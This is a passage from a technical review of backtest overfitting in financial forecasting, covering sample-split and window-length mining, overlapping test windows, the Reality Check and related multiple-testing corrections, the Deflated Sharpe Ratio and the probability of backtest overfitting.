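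The third advantage is that the result no longer depends on one arbitrary test period. *From Cointegration to Out-of-Sample Failure* (2026) studied a strategy that trades the shares of PepsiCo and Coca-Cola against each other when their prices drift apart. In each round, the researcher used two years of data to choose the thresholds for opening and closing trades, then applied them to the next year. In the 2020 test, the strategy made 12 trades and a profit of $13,794, with a Sharpe ratio of 2.14, so a researcher who had tested only on that year would have thought it excellent. In the 2021 and 2022 tests, it made a single trade each year and lost money both times. The best threshold for opening a trade also rose from 1.30 in the first round to 2.15 in the second.

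### When walk-forward scores become selection data

The safeguards described so far protect only the fitting of a model. A researcher who then picks the specification with the best walk-forward score is using the test months for selection, which makes them in-sample. Among 100 worthless, independent specifications, the best Sharpe ratio over the 15 test years will average about 0.65, even though each model was fitted only to past data.

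*Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* (Nikolopoulos, 2026) shows that a walk-forward score can be as safe from this problem as a holdout with a single finalist, provided the researcher picks the winner on separate, earlier data and doesn't revise it after seeing the score.

Nesting satisfies the condition in every round, as long as the researcher runs only one nested procedure. A researcher who tries ten, with different window lengths or lists of settings, and reports the best is still data snooping, now by choosing among whole procedures. Leakage makes this worse because, as Li points out, choosing the best of many specifications favours those that benefit most from a leak, so a small error in the purge gap can determine which one is chosen.

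*KellyBoost* deals with the problem by keeping the score used for selection separate from the score used for performance. It chose settings and inputs on data from 2003 to 2012, then measured performance once, on data from 2013 to 2026, and it never quotes the first score as performance. Lis and colleagues similarly chose all settings on the first 252 observations and call the scores from that stage selection statistics. The drawback is that settings chosen in one early market may work badly in later ones.

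Even a backtest of a single specification uses only one historical sequence of events. *Yield Curve Forecasting using Machine Learning and Econometrics* (2026) warns that a method can overfit the order of those events. Rolling the windows forward keeps that order, so it doesn't remove this risk.

### Mining the split point

A researcher with only one specification still has to choose when testing begins. The example above started at month 61, but month 121 would be just as easy to defend. Hansen and Timmermann (2012), in *Choice of Sample Split in Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation*, worked out what happens when a researcher tries many starting dates and reports the most favourable.

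They compare a benchmark regression with a larger one that has extra predictors, and refit both on an expanding window. The test statistic is the sum of the loss differences divided by the variance of the forecast errors. Suppose there is one extra predictor, it is useless, and the error variance is constant. In a large sample, the statistic then has the same distribution as

√(1 − s) × (Z₁² − Z₂²) + ln s

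Here s is the share of the record before testing begins, and Z₁ and Z₂ are independent standard normal draws. Their squares have the same average, so the statistic averages ln s, which is negative. For the 240-month record with testing from month 61, s is 0.25 and the average is −1.39. The useless predictor is expected to lose to the benchmark because error in estimating its coefficient from limited data makes the forecasts less accurate. This is the protection against overfitted parameters that people hope to get from an out-of-sample test.

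The p-value accounts for this handicap. If the researcher fixes the split in advance, a 5 percent test wrongly favours the useless predictor 5 percent of the time. Hansen and Timmermann simulated a researcher who tries every split from 10 to 90 percent of the record and keeps the smallest p-value.

| Nominal level of the test | False discoveries with one extra predictor | False discoveries with five extra predictors |
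|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.7% | 5.5% |
| 5% | 15% | 22% |
| 10% | 25% | 38% |

With one extra predictor, the smallest p-value across the splits has to be below about 1.3 percent to bring the false discovery rate back to 5 percent. Four independent tests would need roughly the same correction. The correction for searching hundreds of splits is this small because neighbouring splits share most of their test data.

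Late splits are the most misleading. When the extra predictor is useless, the smallest p-value is most likely to come from a split 80 to 90 percent of the way through the record, and searching that range alone produces a false discovery more than 10 percent of the time. This is partly because moving a late split removes a larger share of the test data. In a 240-month record, moving the split from month 24 to month 48 shortens the test period from 216 months to 192, so the two tests are nearly the same. Moving it from month 192 to month 216 halves the test period from 48 months to 24, so the second test can easily give a different result. Searching among late splits therefore gives more chances to find a small p-value by luck.

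Splitting the sample early is best for detecting a predictor that really works, because it leaves the longest test period. In Hansen and Timmermann's analysis, the part of the rescaled statistic that reflects real predictive ability is proportional to √(1 − s), where s is the share of the sample before the split, so it is three times as large with a split at 10 percent as with one at 90 percent. The first few forecasts after an early split come from poorly estimated models, but the benefit of a longer test outweighs this. Common practice is to split late. Hansen and Timmermann cite a textbook by Stock and Watson that recommends a date near the end of the sample, and they note that empirical studies tend to use long estimation periods. The case for splitting early assumes linear models and a stable relation, so it is weaker when the relation may have changed.

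As with models, a whole field can search over splits even if each researcher tries only one. Hansen and Timmermann therefore propose a test that assumes the split was chosen to give the strongest result. The researcher calculates the p-value at every split, takes the smallest, and compares it with the distribution that the smallest p-value would have if the extra predictors were useless. The test uses p-values because the raw statistics are not comparable across splits.

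### Mining the window length

Researchers face the same temptation when they choose the length of the training window. With an expanding window, choosing the length of the first window is the same as choosing the split point. With a rolling window, the length also determines how much data every later model is trained on. *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size* (Rossi and Inoue, 2012) lists some lengths used in exchange rate research: 93 months in Meese and Rogoff, 120 in two later studies, and 216 in another. Papers usually report results for only one length.

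Rossi and Inoue simulated series of 200 observations in which the tested model had no advantage. When they searched every window length from 30 to 170, a 5 percent test produced false discoveries 17.5 to 25.3 percent of the time, depending on the type of test. Trying just five lengths raised the rate to between 13 and 14.5 percent. A longer record does not solve this problem. When the two models compared were not versions of each other, the rate rose from 17.5 percent to about 26 percent in very large samples.

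Their remedy is to calculate the test statistic for every window length in a range fixed beforehand, then use either the largest value or the average, each with its own critical value. For a two-sided comparison at the 5 percent level, a single statistic has to exceed 1.96. If the windows run from 15 to 85 percent of the record, the largest statistic has to exceed 2.75, while the average of the absolute values has to exceed 1.74. The average has a lower critical value because averaging reduces the effect of window lengths that give large statistics by chance.

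These tests also help a researcher who would otherwise have picked one unlucky window length. In one simulation, a predictor worked for the first 80 of 200 periods and then stopped. A test with a 20-period window detected it 93 percent of the time. With a 120-period window, testing began only after the predictor had stopped working, and the detection rate fell to 21 percent. The test based on the largest statistic detected it 94 percent of the time, and the one based on the average 65 percent. But a significant result means only that the model had predictive ability at some point, which may not help somebody who has to forecast next month.

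Rossi and Inoue's application has the same ambiguity. They compared two economic models of exchange rates with a random walk, using monthly data from 1973 to 2008 for up to ten countries, or 17 pairs of model and country. With the 120-month window from earlier research, the economic model forecast significantly better than the random walk in four pairs. The largest-statistic test found predictive ability in 13 pairs, but the average test found it in only four. The favourable results tended to come from short windows, and Rossi and Inoue suggest that the relations were unstable, so that including older data made the forecasts worse on balance. That is plausible, but the gap between the two tests shows how much the evidence depends on particular window lengths. They caution that the results do not account for searching across countries and models.

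A researcher can avoid choosing a window length in hindsight by treating it as one more setting in the nested procedure, so that the length used for each test window is chosen only on earlier data. The researcher must still choose the candidate lengths and the date when testing begins. Hansen and Timmermann hold the model constant and vary the split, whereas White's Reality Check holds the split constant and varies the model, so neither covers a researcher who searches over both. Lis and colleagues dealt more directly with the choice between expanding and rolling training windows. They ran both on the same test dates, kept all 1,584 tests, and calculated a joint correction for the full set.

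## Theory: how much evidence overlapping test windows hold

A researcher who scores a model over 12-month test windows has to decide when each window begins. Starting a new window every month avoids that decision, but it produces many scores from little data.

### Why researchers overlap test windows

In the 240-month record, the first of the 15 disjoint 12-month test windows starts at month 61. There is usually no reason to prefer that start to month 62 or month 67, each of which leaves room for 14 windows. Pooling the windows from all twelve possible starts gives all 169 overlapping windows (15 + 11 × 14), so the result no longer depends on a single start.

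The start date can matter a good deal. Hedegaard and Hodrick, in *Estimating the Risk-Return Tradeoff with Overlapping Data Inference*, found considerable differences between estimates from non-overlapping samples that began on different days. The start date matters less for a plain average over many windows, because every start uses at least 168 of the same 180 months. It matters more for the worst window or the share of windows in which the model outperforms, because a bad year can fall inside one window or be split between two, depending on the start.

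Overlapping windows also show roughly when a model's advantage appeared and when it faded, for example in a chart of the average loss difference over the previous 12 months, updated monthly. Fifteen disjoint windows would date these changes much less precisely.

### The effective number of windows

Suppose the monthly loss differences are independent and all have variance v. The average over an h-month window then has variance v/h. Two windows that start k months apart share h − k months, and each shared month adds v/h² to their covariance. Dividing the covariance, (h − k)v/h², by the variance gives

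correlation = 1 − k/h, for k below h

Two h-month windows that start at least h months apart have no months in common, and their correlation is zero. For 12-month windows, the correlation is 0.92 when they start one month apart and 0.5 when they start six months apart.

The effective number of windows follows from adding up these correlations. With N overlapping windows, and N at least as large as h, it is

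effective number = N / [1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/N)(1 − k/h)], summing over k from 1 to h − 1

This is a special case of a general formula for correlated data, which Zięba (2010) reviews in *Effective Number of Observations and Unbiased Estimators of Variance for Autocorrelated Data*. For 169 windows of 12 months, the bracket equals 11.7, so the effective number is about 14.4.

The overlapping windows hold slightly less evidence than the 15 disjoint windows because their average weights months unevenly. It counts most months twelve times, but months 61 and 240 only once. A simple average of the 180 monthly loss differences is as precise as 15 independent windows. Overlapping the windows therefore does not improve the estimate of the model's average advantage.

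A researcher who treats the 169 scores as independent divides their standard deviation by √169 instead of √14.4, which makes the standard error about 3.4 times too small. A two-sided test at the 5 percent level would then show a "significant" difference about 57 percent of the time for a model exactly as good as the benchmark. The same formula gives Sheppert's nine two-year windows, which started a year apart, an effective number of about 4.8.

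Positive correlation between the months themselves makes the average even less precise. If each month's loss difference has a correlation of 0.2 with the next month's, and the correlation fades geometrically as the months get further apart, the correct standard error is about 22 percent larger than it would be for independent months.

### One episode, counted many times

Suppose a model beats the benchmark by 1 unit a month in months 145 to 156 and loses by 0.05 units in each of the other 168 test months. That year is a dominant period because the average loss difference is 0.02 with it and −0.05 without it.

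Twenty-three of the 169 12-month windows contain at least one month of that year, and the model wins in all 23. When the months from 61 onward are split into 15 disjoint windows, it wins in only one. A reader could therefore mistake the 23 wins for a recurring advantage.

Longer windows make the repetition worse:

| Window length in months | Overlapping windows | Effective number | Naive standard error too small by a factor of | Windows won thanks to the one good year |
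|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 169 | 14.4 | 3.4 | 23 (14%) |
| 36 | 145 | 4.4 | 5.7 | 45 (31%) |
| 60 | 121 | 2.4 | 7.1 | 67 (55%) |
| 120 | 61 | 1.2 | 7.1 | 61 (100%) |

The 120-month windows run from months 61–180 to months 121–240, so all 61 include months 121 to 180. A model that beats the benchmark by enough in a single year of that stretch will beat it in all 61 windows. A report that the model "beat the benchmark in every ten-year period" would then be true, even though the result depended on one year.

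The 61 scores are also identical, because every window contains the same twelve gains and 108 small losses. Their standard deviation is zero, so a naive standard error would be zero and the result would look infinitely significant. Ordinary data show a milder form of the same problem. When monthly loss differences are independent, scores from overlapping 120-month windows vary much less among themselves than scores from separate ten-year periods would. A researcher who estimates the spread from 61 such scores gets a standard error about 17 times too small, not 7.

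Real records can have the same problem. Kim, Nelson and Startz (1988), in *Mean Reversion in Stock Prices*, traced the well-known mean reversion in multi-year share returns to the period from 1926 to 1946.

### Going back to the months

Grouping months into windows creates the overlap, so the researcher can remove it by using the monthly values directly. The standard error of the average loss difference is then the standard deviation of the 180 monthly values divided by √180. If neighbouring months are correlated, the researcher still has to correct for that, but usually over a few months rather than a whole window length.

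Britten-Jones, Neuberger and Nolte (2011), in *Improved Inference in Regression with Overlapping Observations*, extended the idea to regressions. Suppose r is the list of one-month returns, A is the matrix that adds them up into overlapping h-month returns, and X holds the predictors. The usual regression is Ar = Xβ + u, and its errors u are correlated because of the overlap. They replace it with

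r = X̃β + ũ, where X̃ = A′X(X′AA′X)⁻¹X′X

Each one-month return now appears only once, matched with a combination of the predictors from every window that includes it. The estimated coefficients are unchanged, but the overlap no longer makes the errors correlated, so ordinary standard errors work much better.

This remedy needs data for the shorter periods, which are sometimes unavailable. It also doesn't suit forecasts of twelve-month returns, because the squared error of such a forecast can't be split into twelve monthly squared errors. The outcomes of these forecasts overlap even without grouping.

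### Hansen–Hodrick and Newey–West standard errors

Econometricians usually keep the overlapping scores and correct the standard error. Let c₀ be the sample variance of the N scores, and cₖ the sample covariance between scores k months apart. The estimated variance of the average is

(1/N) [c₀ + 2 Σ wₖcₖ], summing over k from 1 to L

and the standard error is its square root. The Hansen–Hodrick method, from 1980, gives every covariance full weight and stops at L = h − 1, beyond which the windows share no months. The Newey–West method, from 1987, uses wₖ = 1 − k/(L + 1), so more distant covariances count for less. These declining weights guarantee that the estimated variance is never negative.

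The weights that provide that guarantee also tend to make the standard error too small. For 12-month windows and independent months, the bracket should come to about 12 times the variance of one score. Even if the researcher knew the covariances exactly, Newey–West weights with L = 12 would give only 8.3 times, which makes the standard error 17 percent too small. Doubling L to 24 cuts the shortfall to 8 percent, but with real data the researcher then has to estimate more covariances, each with its own error.

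Hansen–Hodrick avoids the shortfall in the weights, but it can produce a negative variance, which gives no standard error. With the 61 windows of 120 months, its estimated variance is exactly zero whatever the data. Every pair of those windows overlaps, so the estimator adds up the products of every pair of deviations from the average. That total equals the square of the sum of the deviations, and deviations from an average always sum to zero.

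Both methods must estimate from the data how much independent windows differ, and a record with few independent windows contains little information about that. Measuring the scores against their own average also lowers the estimate, because it creates a spurious negative correlation between distant scores.

Britten-Jones and colleagues measured how much overlapping returns distort confidence intervals, using simulations of 50,000 artificial records each. They regressed the returns on a persistent but useless predictor and checked how often a 95 percent confidence interval contained the true coefficient of zero.

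| Method | 250 observations, 3-period returns | 100 observations, 12-period returns |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary standard errors, overlap ignored | 78% | 58% |
| Newey–West, L equal to the return horizon | 90% | 78% |
| Hansen–Hodrick | 91% | 76% |
| One-period regression, ordinary standard errors | 95% | 95% |

A sample of 100 observations contains only about eight disjoint 12-period returns, and the standard corrections produce false discoveries more than four times as often as they should. The one-period regression almost removes this problem, but only in the simple case where returns are unpredictable. When returns were predictable, its coverage with 100 observations fell to 84 percent, which was still better than the 73 percent for both Newey–West and Hansen–Hodrick.

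The gap was even larger in their application to national share indices. They asked whether countries whose shares had beaten the American market over one period did worse over the next, using 16 countries and data from January 1982 to May 2007. At a horizon of ten years, the Newey–West t-statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error) was −7.32, which seemed to be overwhelming evidence of a reversal, but the one-period regression gave −0.50. Each observation needed ten years of returns before it and ten after, so the ten-year outcomes could begin only between early 1992 and the spring of 1997, and all of them included the years 1998 to 2001.

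### Block bootstrap and disjoint windows

A bootstrap estimates the uncertainty of a score by building many artificial histories out of the real one. Drawing single months at random would destroy any correlation between neighbouring months, so a block bootstrap draws runs of consecutive months instead. With 180 monthly loss differences and 12-month blocks, it goes like this:

1. Choose 15 blocks at random from the 169 possible ones, allowing repeats.
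2. Join them into an artificial history of 180 months.
3. Form the overlapping windows in that history and calculate the statistic of interest, such as the average score or the share of windows won.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and use the spread of the results as a measure of uncertainty.

The researcher should resample the months and form the windows afterwards. The blocks then only need to be long enough to preserve the correlation between monthly loss differences. Resampling the window scores themselves would take blocks much longer than a window, and few such blocks fit into a short record. (White's Reality Check also uses a bootstrap, to allow for many models at once.)

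For the model with one good year, about 11 percent of the artificial histories contain none of that year, while others contain parts of it two or three times. The model's average is negative in about 36 percent of the artificial histories, so the evidence for it is much weaker than 61 wins out of 61 suggest. But the bootstrap can only rearrange the existing record, so it can't show how often such a year occurs.

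Reporting disjoint windows alongside the overlapping ones is a cruder check, but harder to misread. If the windows are independent and roughly normal, an ordinary t-test on their scores is valid. The test is more demanding when there are fewer windows. At the two-sided 5 percent level, the t-statistic has to exceed 2.14 with 15 windows, 2.78 with five and 4.30 with three. Only one 120-month window fits into the 180 test months without overlap, and a single score has no standard error. To avoid choosing a lucky start date for the first window, the researcher can fix the date in advance, or report the result for every possible start date without counting those results as separate tests.

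### What overlap does add

Overlapping windows don't improve estimates of the plain average, but they do help with some other statistics. In *On Estimates of Long-Run Rates of Return*, Hasbrouck (1983) compared several ways of estimating long-run returns and preferred, in most circumstances, an overlapping method that wraps around from the end of the record to the beginning. It was more precise than the simple unbiased method, needed little extra computation, and discarded no data when the record didn't divide evenly into periods.

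Overlap helps most with estimating variability. People who run computer simulations of queues or factories often divide one long run into batches and use the spread of the batch averages to judge how precise the overall average is. *Overlapping Batch Means* (Alexopoulos, Goldsman and Wilson, 2011) explains that with large batches and a long run, the variance estimate from overlapping batches has about two thirds the variance of the estimate from disjoint ones. For a run 15 batches long, the paper's formulas give about 21 effective degrees of freedom for overlapping batches and 14 for disjoint ones. The overall average is the same either way, so overlap only makes the estimate of its uncertainty more reliable, provided the researcher uses a formula that allows for the overlap.

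The share of windows won falls in between. If loss differences are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, the share among the 169 overlapping windows is about as precise as the share among 20 independent windows, compared with the 15 that fit without overlap. In psychology, *Time delay embedding increases estimation precision of models of intraindividual variability* makes a similar case for overlapping samples for estimating the frequency of a cycle or the slope of a trend within one person's data.

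Richardson and Smith (1991), in *Tests of financial models in the presence of overlapping observations*, made the theoretical case for using overlapping data in finance. They calculated the dependence that the overlap creates instead of estimating it from the data, which left only a few unknown parameters and made the tests fairly accurate in small samples. They also worked out how much the overlapping observations add. But according to Britten-Jones and colleagues, the standard errors are valid only if the predictors are past returns and returns are uncorrelated over time with constant variance.

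### Long-horizon prediction

In a regression, the benefit of overlap depends on how quickly the predictor changes. Boudoukh and Richardson (1994), in *The Statistics of Long-Horizon Regressions Revisited*, derived formulas for comparing overlapping and disjoint data. In a simple case, returns are unpredictable and the predictor's correlation with its own past falls by a factor ρ each month. With T months of data and J-month returns, overlapping observations in a large sample are then worth about

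T / [1 + 2 Σ (1 − j/J)ρʲ], summing over j from 1 to J − 1

disjoint ones. Fifty years of monthly data contain 600 months, or ten disjoint five-year periods. With ρ = 0.7, overlapping observations are worth about 111 disjoint ones. With ρ = 0.9 they are worth 37, and with ρ = 0.99 only 12.

The predictors that matter most for long-run share returns are near the bottom of that range. For example, the ratio of dividends to share prices and the return over the following five years both barely change from one month to the next, so neighbouring observations are almost identical. In *Biases in Long-Horizon Predictive Regressions*, Boudoukh, Israel and Richardson (2020) confirmed in simulations that overlap makes estimates much more precise when the predictor changes quickly, but hardly improves them when it is very persistent.

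They also found that overlap increases a bias in the estimates themselves, which no correction to the standard error can remove. When share prices rise unexpectedly, the dividend–price ratio falls, and in short records this link makes the ratio look like a better predictor of returns than it is. Despite the extra observations, the bias was larger with overlapping data than with disjoint data at every multi-month horizon they examined, by up to about 20 percent in their formulas for 600 months. After they corrected for the bias, the apparently large effect of the dividend–price ratio in data from 1947 to 2009 became small, and most of the evidence from other popular valuation ratios disappeared, with a couple of exceptions.

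Some evidence for long-horizon prediction remains. In annual American data up to 2008, Britten-Jones and colleagues tested whether a high ratio of share prices to earnings predicted low returns over the next ten years. When they used the one-period regression, the t-statistic went from −3.09 to −2.13, which is still significant by the usual threshold. But they did not correct for the bias that Boudoukh, Israel and Richardson describe, so −2.13 probably overstates the evidence.

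Boudoukh, Richardson and Whitelaw (2005), in *The Myth of Long-Horizon Predictability*, found that estimates at different horizons can have correlations of around 99 percent even when returns are unpredictable. A lucky result at one horizon will therefore tend to appear at the others, so finding a relation at one, three and five years adds little evidence that it is real, though researchers sometimes argue that it does. The same applies to a backtest reported for several lengths of test window. With 180 independent monthly loss differences, the average score over 12-month windows and the average over 36-month windows have a correlation of 0.97, so reporting both provides little more evidence than reporting one.

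## Statistical tests that account for every model tried

A correct standard error is enough to judge one model that a researcher picked in advance. To judge the best of several thousand, the researcher also needs to know how high the best score would be if none of the models had any merit.

### The Reality Check

White tests the hypothesis that even the best model is no better than the benchmark:

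highest expected loss difference among all the models ≤ 0

The test statistic is the highest average loss difference that any model achieved, multiplied by √n, where n is the number of test periods.

A simple way to allow for the size of a search is the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the winner's p-value by the number of models. It is safe whatever the correlations between the models, but it treats 3,654 nearly identical models like 3,654 unrelated ones. White wanted a test that takes the correlations from the data. If every model were exactly as good as the benchmark, their average loss differences over a long record would behave like correlated normal draws. No formula gives the distribution of the largest of these, so White estimates it with a bootstrap. For 180 test months it works like this:

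1. Make a table of loss differences, with a row for each month and a column for each model.
2. Build an artificial history by copying rows. Start at a random month. After each row, jump to a new random month with probability q, and otherwise continue with the next month, returning to the first month after the last. Stop at 180 rows.
3. For each model, calculate the average loss difference in the artificial history and subtract its average in the real one.
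4. Multiply the largest of these differences by √180 and record it.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 at least 500 times. The p-value is the share of recorded values that exceed the real test statistic.

Step 2 is the stationary bootstrap, a form of block bootstrap that Politis and Romano introduced in 1994. Its blocks vary in length and average 1/q months. The subtraction in step 3 makes every model as good as the benchmark on average, so any lead the best model has over the benchmark in an artificial history is luck. The test accounts for correlation between models by using the same rows for all of them, so two models that win and lose together in the real record also do so in the artificial ones.

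White proves that the researcher doesn't have to refit thousands of models for each artificial history if the models are fitted and scored by the same criterion, such as squared error, or if the test period is short compared with the training data. Corradi and Swanson (2011) review later versions of the test for expanding windows in which errors in the estimated parameters still matter. White's test also works with rolling windows and on a holdout, where it can correct for having several finalists.

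### 3,654 models of the S&P 500

White applied the test to the 3,654 regressions built from 29 indicators, using 500 artificial histories and q = 0.5. He scored the models by squared error and by how often they predicted the direction of the market correctly, and a different model won on each measure. The naive p-value in the table comes from running the same bootstrap on the winner alone, as if he had tried no other model.

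| Measure | Best model | Benchmark | Naive p-value | Reality Check p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root mean squared error, percent a day | 0.6373 | 0.6410 | 0.107 | 0.367 |
| Days with the direction correct | 54.7% | 50.8% | 0.0036 | 0.204 |

The best model predicted the direction correctly on 415 of the 758 test days, 30 more than the benchmark. Its naive p-value was 0.0036, which many readers would have taken as strong evidence. The corrected p-value was about 0.2, meaning that a search like this would produce a winner at least that good about one time in five even if all the models were useless.

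The winner needed this correction even though White had fitted every model only to earlier days.

The example also shows how much the correlations between models matter. The Bonferroni correction would multiply 0.0036 by 3,654 to get 13, which is capped at a p-value of 1. The Reality Check's p-value of 0.204 is about what 60 independent models would produce, though the 60 is a rough figure because 0.0036 corresponds to only about two of the 500 artificial histories. White also plotted the p-value as the search went on. It dropped whenever a new best model appeared and otherwise rose slowly, with long flat stretches where new models resembled old ones. Searching through many similar models therefore need not make a real discovery look insignificant.

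White's theory does not strictly cover the directional measure, because the score jumps when a forecast crosses zero. For that measure, White relied on simulations with Ryan Sullivan, in which the Reality Check worked well. The test was also usually conservative in those simulations, producing fewer false discoveries than its nominal level allows.

### Why poor models weaken the Reality Check

One reason is that the Reality Check assumes the worst case, in which every model is exactly as good as the benchmark. Step 3 gives a very poor model the same expected score of zero as a promising one, so chance variation in the poor model's score raises the threshold that the other models must exceed.

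Suppose a researcher tests ten sensible models whose scores are independent and equally noisy, and one of them has a true advantage of three standard errors. To be significant at the 5 percent level, a model has to score 2.57 standard errors above zero, and the good model has a 67 percent chance of doing so. The researcher then adds 990 models that are far worse than the benchmark. These models have practically no chance of getting the best score, but they raise the required score to 3.88, and the good model's chance of reaching it falls to 19 percent.

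Noisy models similarly weaken the Reality Check. Suppose there are only two models, and the loss differences of one have ten times the standard deviation of the other's. The steadier model has the higher average, four of its own standard errors above zero. The Reality Check compares averages without adjusting for each model's noise. A useless model as noisy as the noisier of the two would beat the steadier model's average by luck about a third of the time, so the p-value is about 0.34.

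Peter Hansen's test of superior predictive ability, published in 2005, deals with both problems. According to *Stepwise Multiple Testing as Formalized Data Snooping* (Romano and Wolf, 2005), it reduces the influence of models that do significantly worse than the benchmark, and it divides each model's score by its standard error before taking the maximum. Hansen treats a model as poor if its average is more than √(2 ln ln n) standard errors below zero, which is about 1.8 for 180 test months. The model's artificial scores then centre on its actual average instead of on zero, so it rarely produces the maximum. In the example with 990 hopeless models, this would bring the required score back to about 2.57.

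### Finding every good model

Hansen's test, like White's, establishes only whether the apparent winner beats the benchmark. A trader with 50 ideas may want to know how many of them are worth using. Romano and Wolf designed a stepwise method for this purpose:

1. Rank the models by score, and use the bootstrap to find the level that the highest score among all of them would exceed only 5 percent of the time by luck.
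2. Accept every model that scores above that level.
3. Remove the accepted models, and find the corresponding level for the maximum of those that remain.
4. Continue until a round accepts nobody.

Suppose that, of ten independent and equally noisy models, six score above the first-round threshold of 2.57, one scores 2.4 and one scores 1.9. The first round accepts the six. With four models left, the threshold falls to 2.23, so the model at 2.4 also passes. With three left, the threshold falls to 2.12, and the model at 1.9 fails. A single round would have missed the model at 2.4. The gain from repeated rounds is much smaller when good models are rare, because removing one winner from 3,654 candidates hardly lowers the threshold for the rest.

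Despite the extra rounds, the familywise error rate stays at or below 5 percent in large samples. Romano and Wolf prove that this holds whichever models are good, a property they call strong control. White proved only weak control, which limits false discoveries when every model is useless. The difference matters to anyone who acts on a whole list of accepted models, because if three of seven are truly good, weak control gives no assurance about the other four.

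Like Hansen, Romano and Wolf recommend dividing scores by their standard errors, but they recalculate the standard errors within each artificial history, while Hansen reuses the original ones. They also suggest running the method in reverse to find models that are worse than a simple benchmark. A forecaster could then drop those models and average the forecasts of the rest, since a simple average is often hard to beat.

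### Haircuts and the Deflated Sharpe Ratio

The tests above need the full return history of every model, but investors often have only the winner's Sharpe ratio and some idea of how many rules the researcher tried. *Avoiding Backtesting Overfitting by Covariance-Penalties* (2019) describes a "haircut" that Harvey and Liu proposed for this situation. The haircut converts the Sharpe ratio into a p-value, corrects that p-value for the number of trials, and converts the result back into a Sharpe ratio.

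Suppose the best of 20 rules has an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.0 over ten years. That ratio is 3.16 standard errors above zero, with a two-sided p-value of 0.0016. The Bonferroni correction multiplies the p-value by 20, to 0.031, which corresponds to 2.15 standard errors. This reduces the ratio to 0.68, a haircut of about a third. If the ratio had been 2.0, the same procedure would have left 1.85, a haircut of 8 percent. The right haircut therefore varies between backtests, and it also depends heavily on which correction the investor uses.

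Bailey and López de Prado proposed the Deflated Sharpe Ratio, which also adjusts for non-normal returns:

DSR = Φ( (SR − SR₀) √(T − 1) / √(1 − skewness × SR + ¼ (kurtosis − 1) × SR²) )

SR is the winner's Sharpe ratio per period, T is the number of periods, and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The threshold SR₀ is the Sharpe ratio that luck alone would give the best rule. It equals the expected maximum of N standard normal draws, multiplied by the standard deviation of the Sharpe ratios across all the trials. Negative skewness means that large losses are more common than large gains, and high kurtosis means that extreme returns of either kind are common. (Normal returns have a skewness of 0 and a kurtosis of 3.)

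Suppose a rule has a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.25 over 180 months, or 0.87 a year. If the researcher tried nothing else, SR₀ is zero and the DSR is 0.9995. If the rule is the best of 100 independent ones, and their Sharpe ratios vary as much as noise alone would make them vary, SR₀ is 0.19 and the DSR falls to 0.79. If the returns also have a skewness of −2 and a kurtosis of 10, as those of a strategy with occasional heavy losses might, the DSR falls to 0.74.

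A DSR of 0.79 means that a rule with a true ratio of exactly SR₀ would have had a 79 percent chance of scoring below 0.25. It is not the probability that the rule is good. Requiring a DSR of 0.95 is far stricter than the 5 percent test that users may take it for. If 100 independent rules are all worthless, the chance that the best one passes is below 0.2 percent. This is because the formula uses the standard error of a single score, while the best of 100 scores varies much less from one search to another. As a result, good rules will often fail.

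The main criticism of the DSR concerns its inputs. *Learning low-frequency temporal patterns for quantitative trading* (2020) notes that researchers rarely consider the number of independent trials or the variance across trials, and that it is hard to determine whether trials are independent. The usual solution is to cluster similar rules and count each cluster as one trial.

*Systematic Asset Allocation using Flexible Views for South African Markets* (2019) shows how much this choice matters. The researchers ran 2,304 trials on 179 months of data, and a clustering algorithm reduced them to nine. The strategy's monthly Sharpe ratio was 0.09 and the threshold was 0.11, which gave a DSR of 0.40. With the same variance across trials, the DSR would have been about 0.02 if all 2,304 trials had been counted as independent, and nearly 0.9 if only one had been counted. The strategy fails a 0.95 requirement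 in all three cases, but a stronger strategy could have passed or failed depending on the clustering.

Even the raw count of trials depends on how the researcher picked the result to report. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (2026), a review of backtests of trading agents built on language models, gives the example of a search over four prompts and three memory settings, with five runs of each combination. A researcher who compares the five-run averages chooses among 12 configurations, while one who reports the best single run chooses from a larger set, up to all 60 runs. The review adds that a log of trials should include failed candidates, revisions made after looking at returns, and decisions about when to stop. The studies it examined did not report enough of this history to calculate a DSR.

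The variance across trials is also hard to estimate. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* used a theoretical variance because most of its 545 logged trials produced prediction scores of various kinds instead of Sharpe ratios. For strategies added later, it counted all 1,620 trials then in the log, which raises the daily threshold from 0.26 to roughly 0.29. *What survives honest evaluation?* included some strategies that were designed to cheat, and it left them out of the calculation because a few absurdly high Sharpe ratios would have inflated the variance and raised the threshold for every honest strategy.

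### The probability of backtest overfitting

Bailey and colleagues took a different approach in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*. They test the act of choosing, by repeating it many times on parts of the record:

1. Collect the returns of every rule tried, and cut the record into an even number of equal blocks.
2. Pick half of the blocks and find the rule that did best on them.
3. Rank that rule against all the others on the remaining blocks.
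4. Repeat for every possible way of picking half of the blocks.

The probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) is the share of splits in which the rule chosen on one half of the data ranks below the median on the other half. Sixteen blocks allow 12,870 splits, so the table uses a smaller example with four blocks and three rules, and gives each rule's return in percent.

| Rule | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Average |
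|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| B | 8 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1.25 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |

Rule B has the best average over the whole record, so an ordinary backtest would choose it. There are six ways to pick two blocks. In the three that include block 1, B is best on the chosen blocks but ranks last on the other two. In the remaining three, A is best on the chosen blocks and ranks second on the others, which is the median. The PBO is therefore 3/6, or 50 percent, which means that the best rule on one half often does poorly on the other. Here that happens because B's high average depends on a single block.

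The method assumes no particular distribution of returns, and it uses the whole record for both choosing and testing. But the splits overlap heavily. Two halves drawn at random from 16 blocks share four of their eight blocks on average, so 12,870 splits contain far less evidence than 12,870 independent tests would. The estimate can therefore be very noisy. If a researcher compares two rules that are equally worthless and have independent returns, the PBO is about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100 percent, so about one such comparison in ten would give a reassuring PBO below 10 percent.

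The PBO also depends on which losers are in the set. Poor models make it too lenient, whereas they make the Reality Check too strict. Suppose three worthless rules compete with three terrible ones that always do worse. The in-sample winner will always be one of the worthless three and will rank in the top half out of sample, so the PBO is zero.

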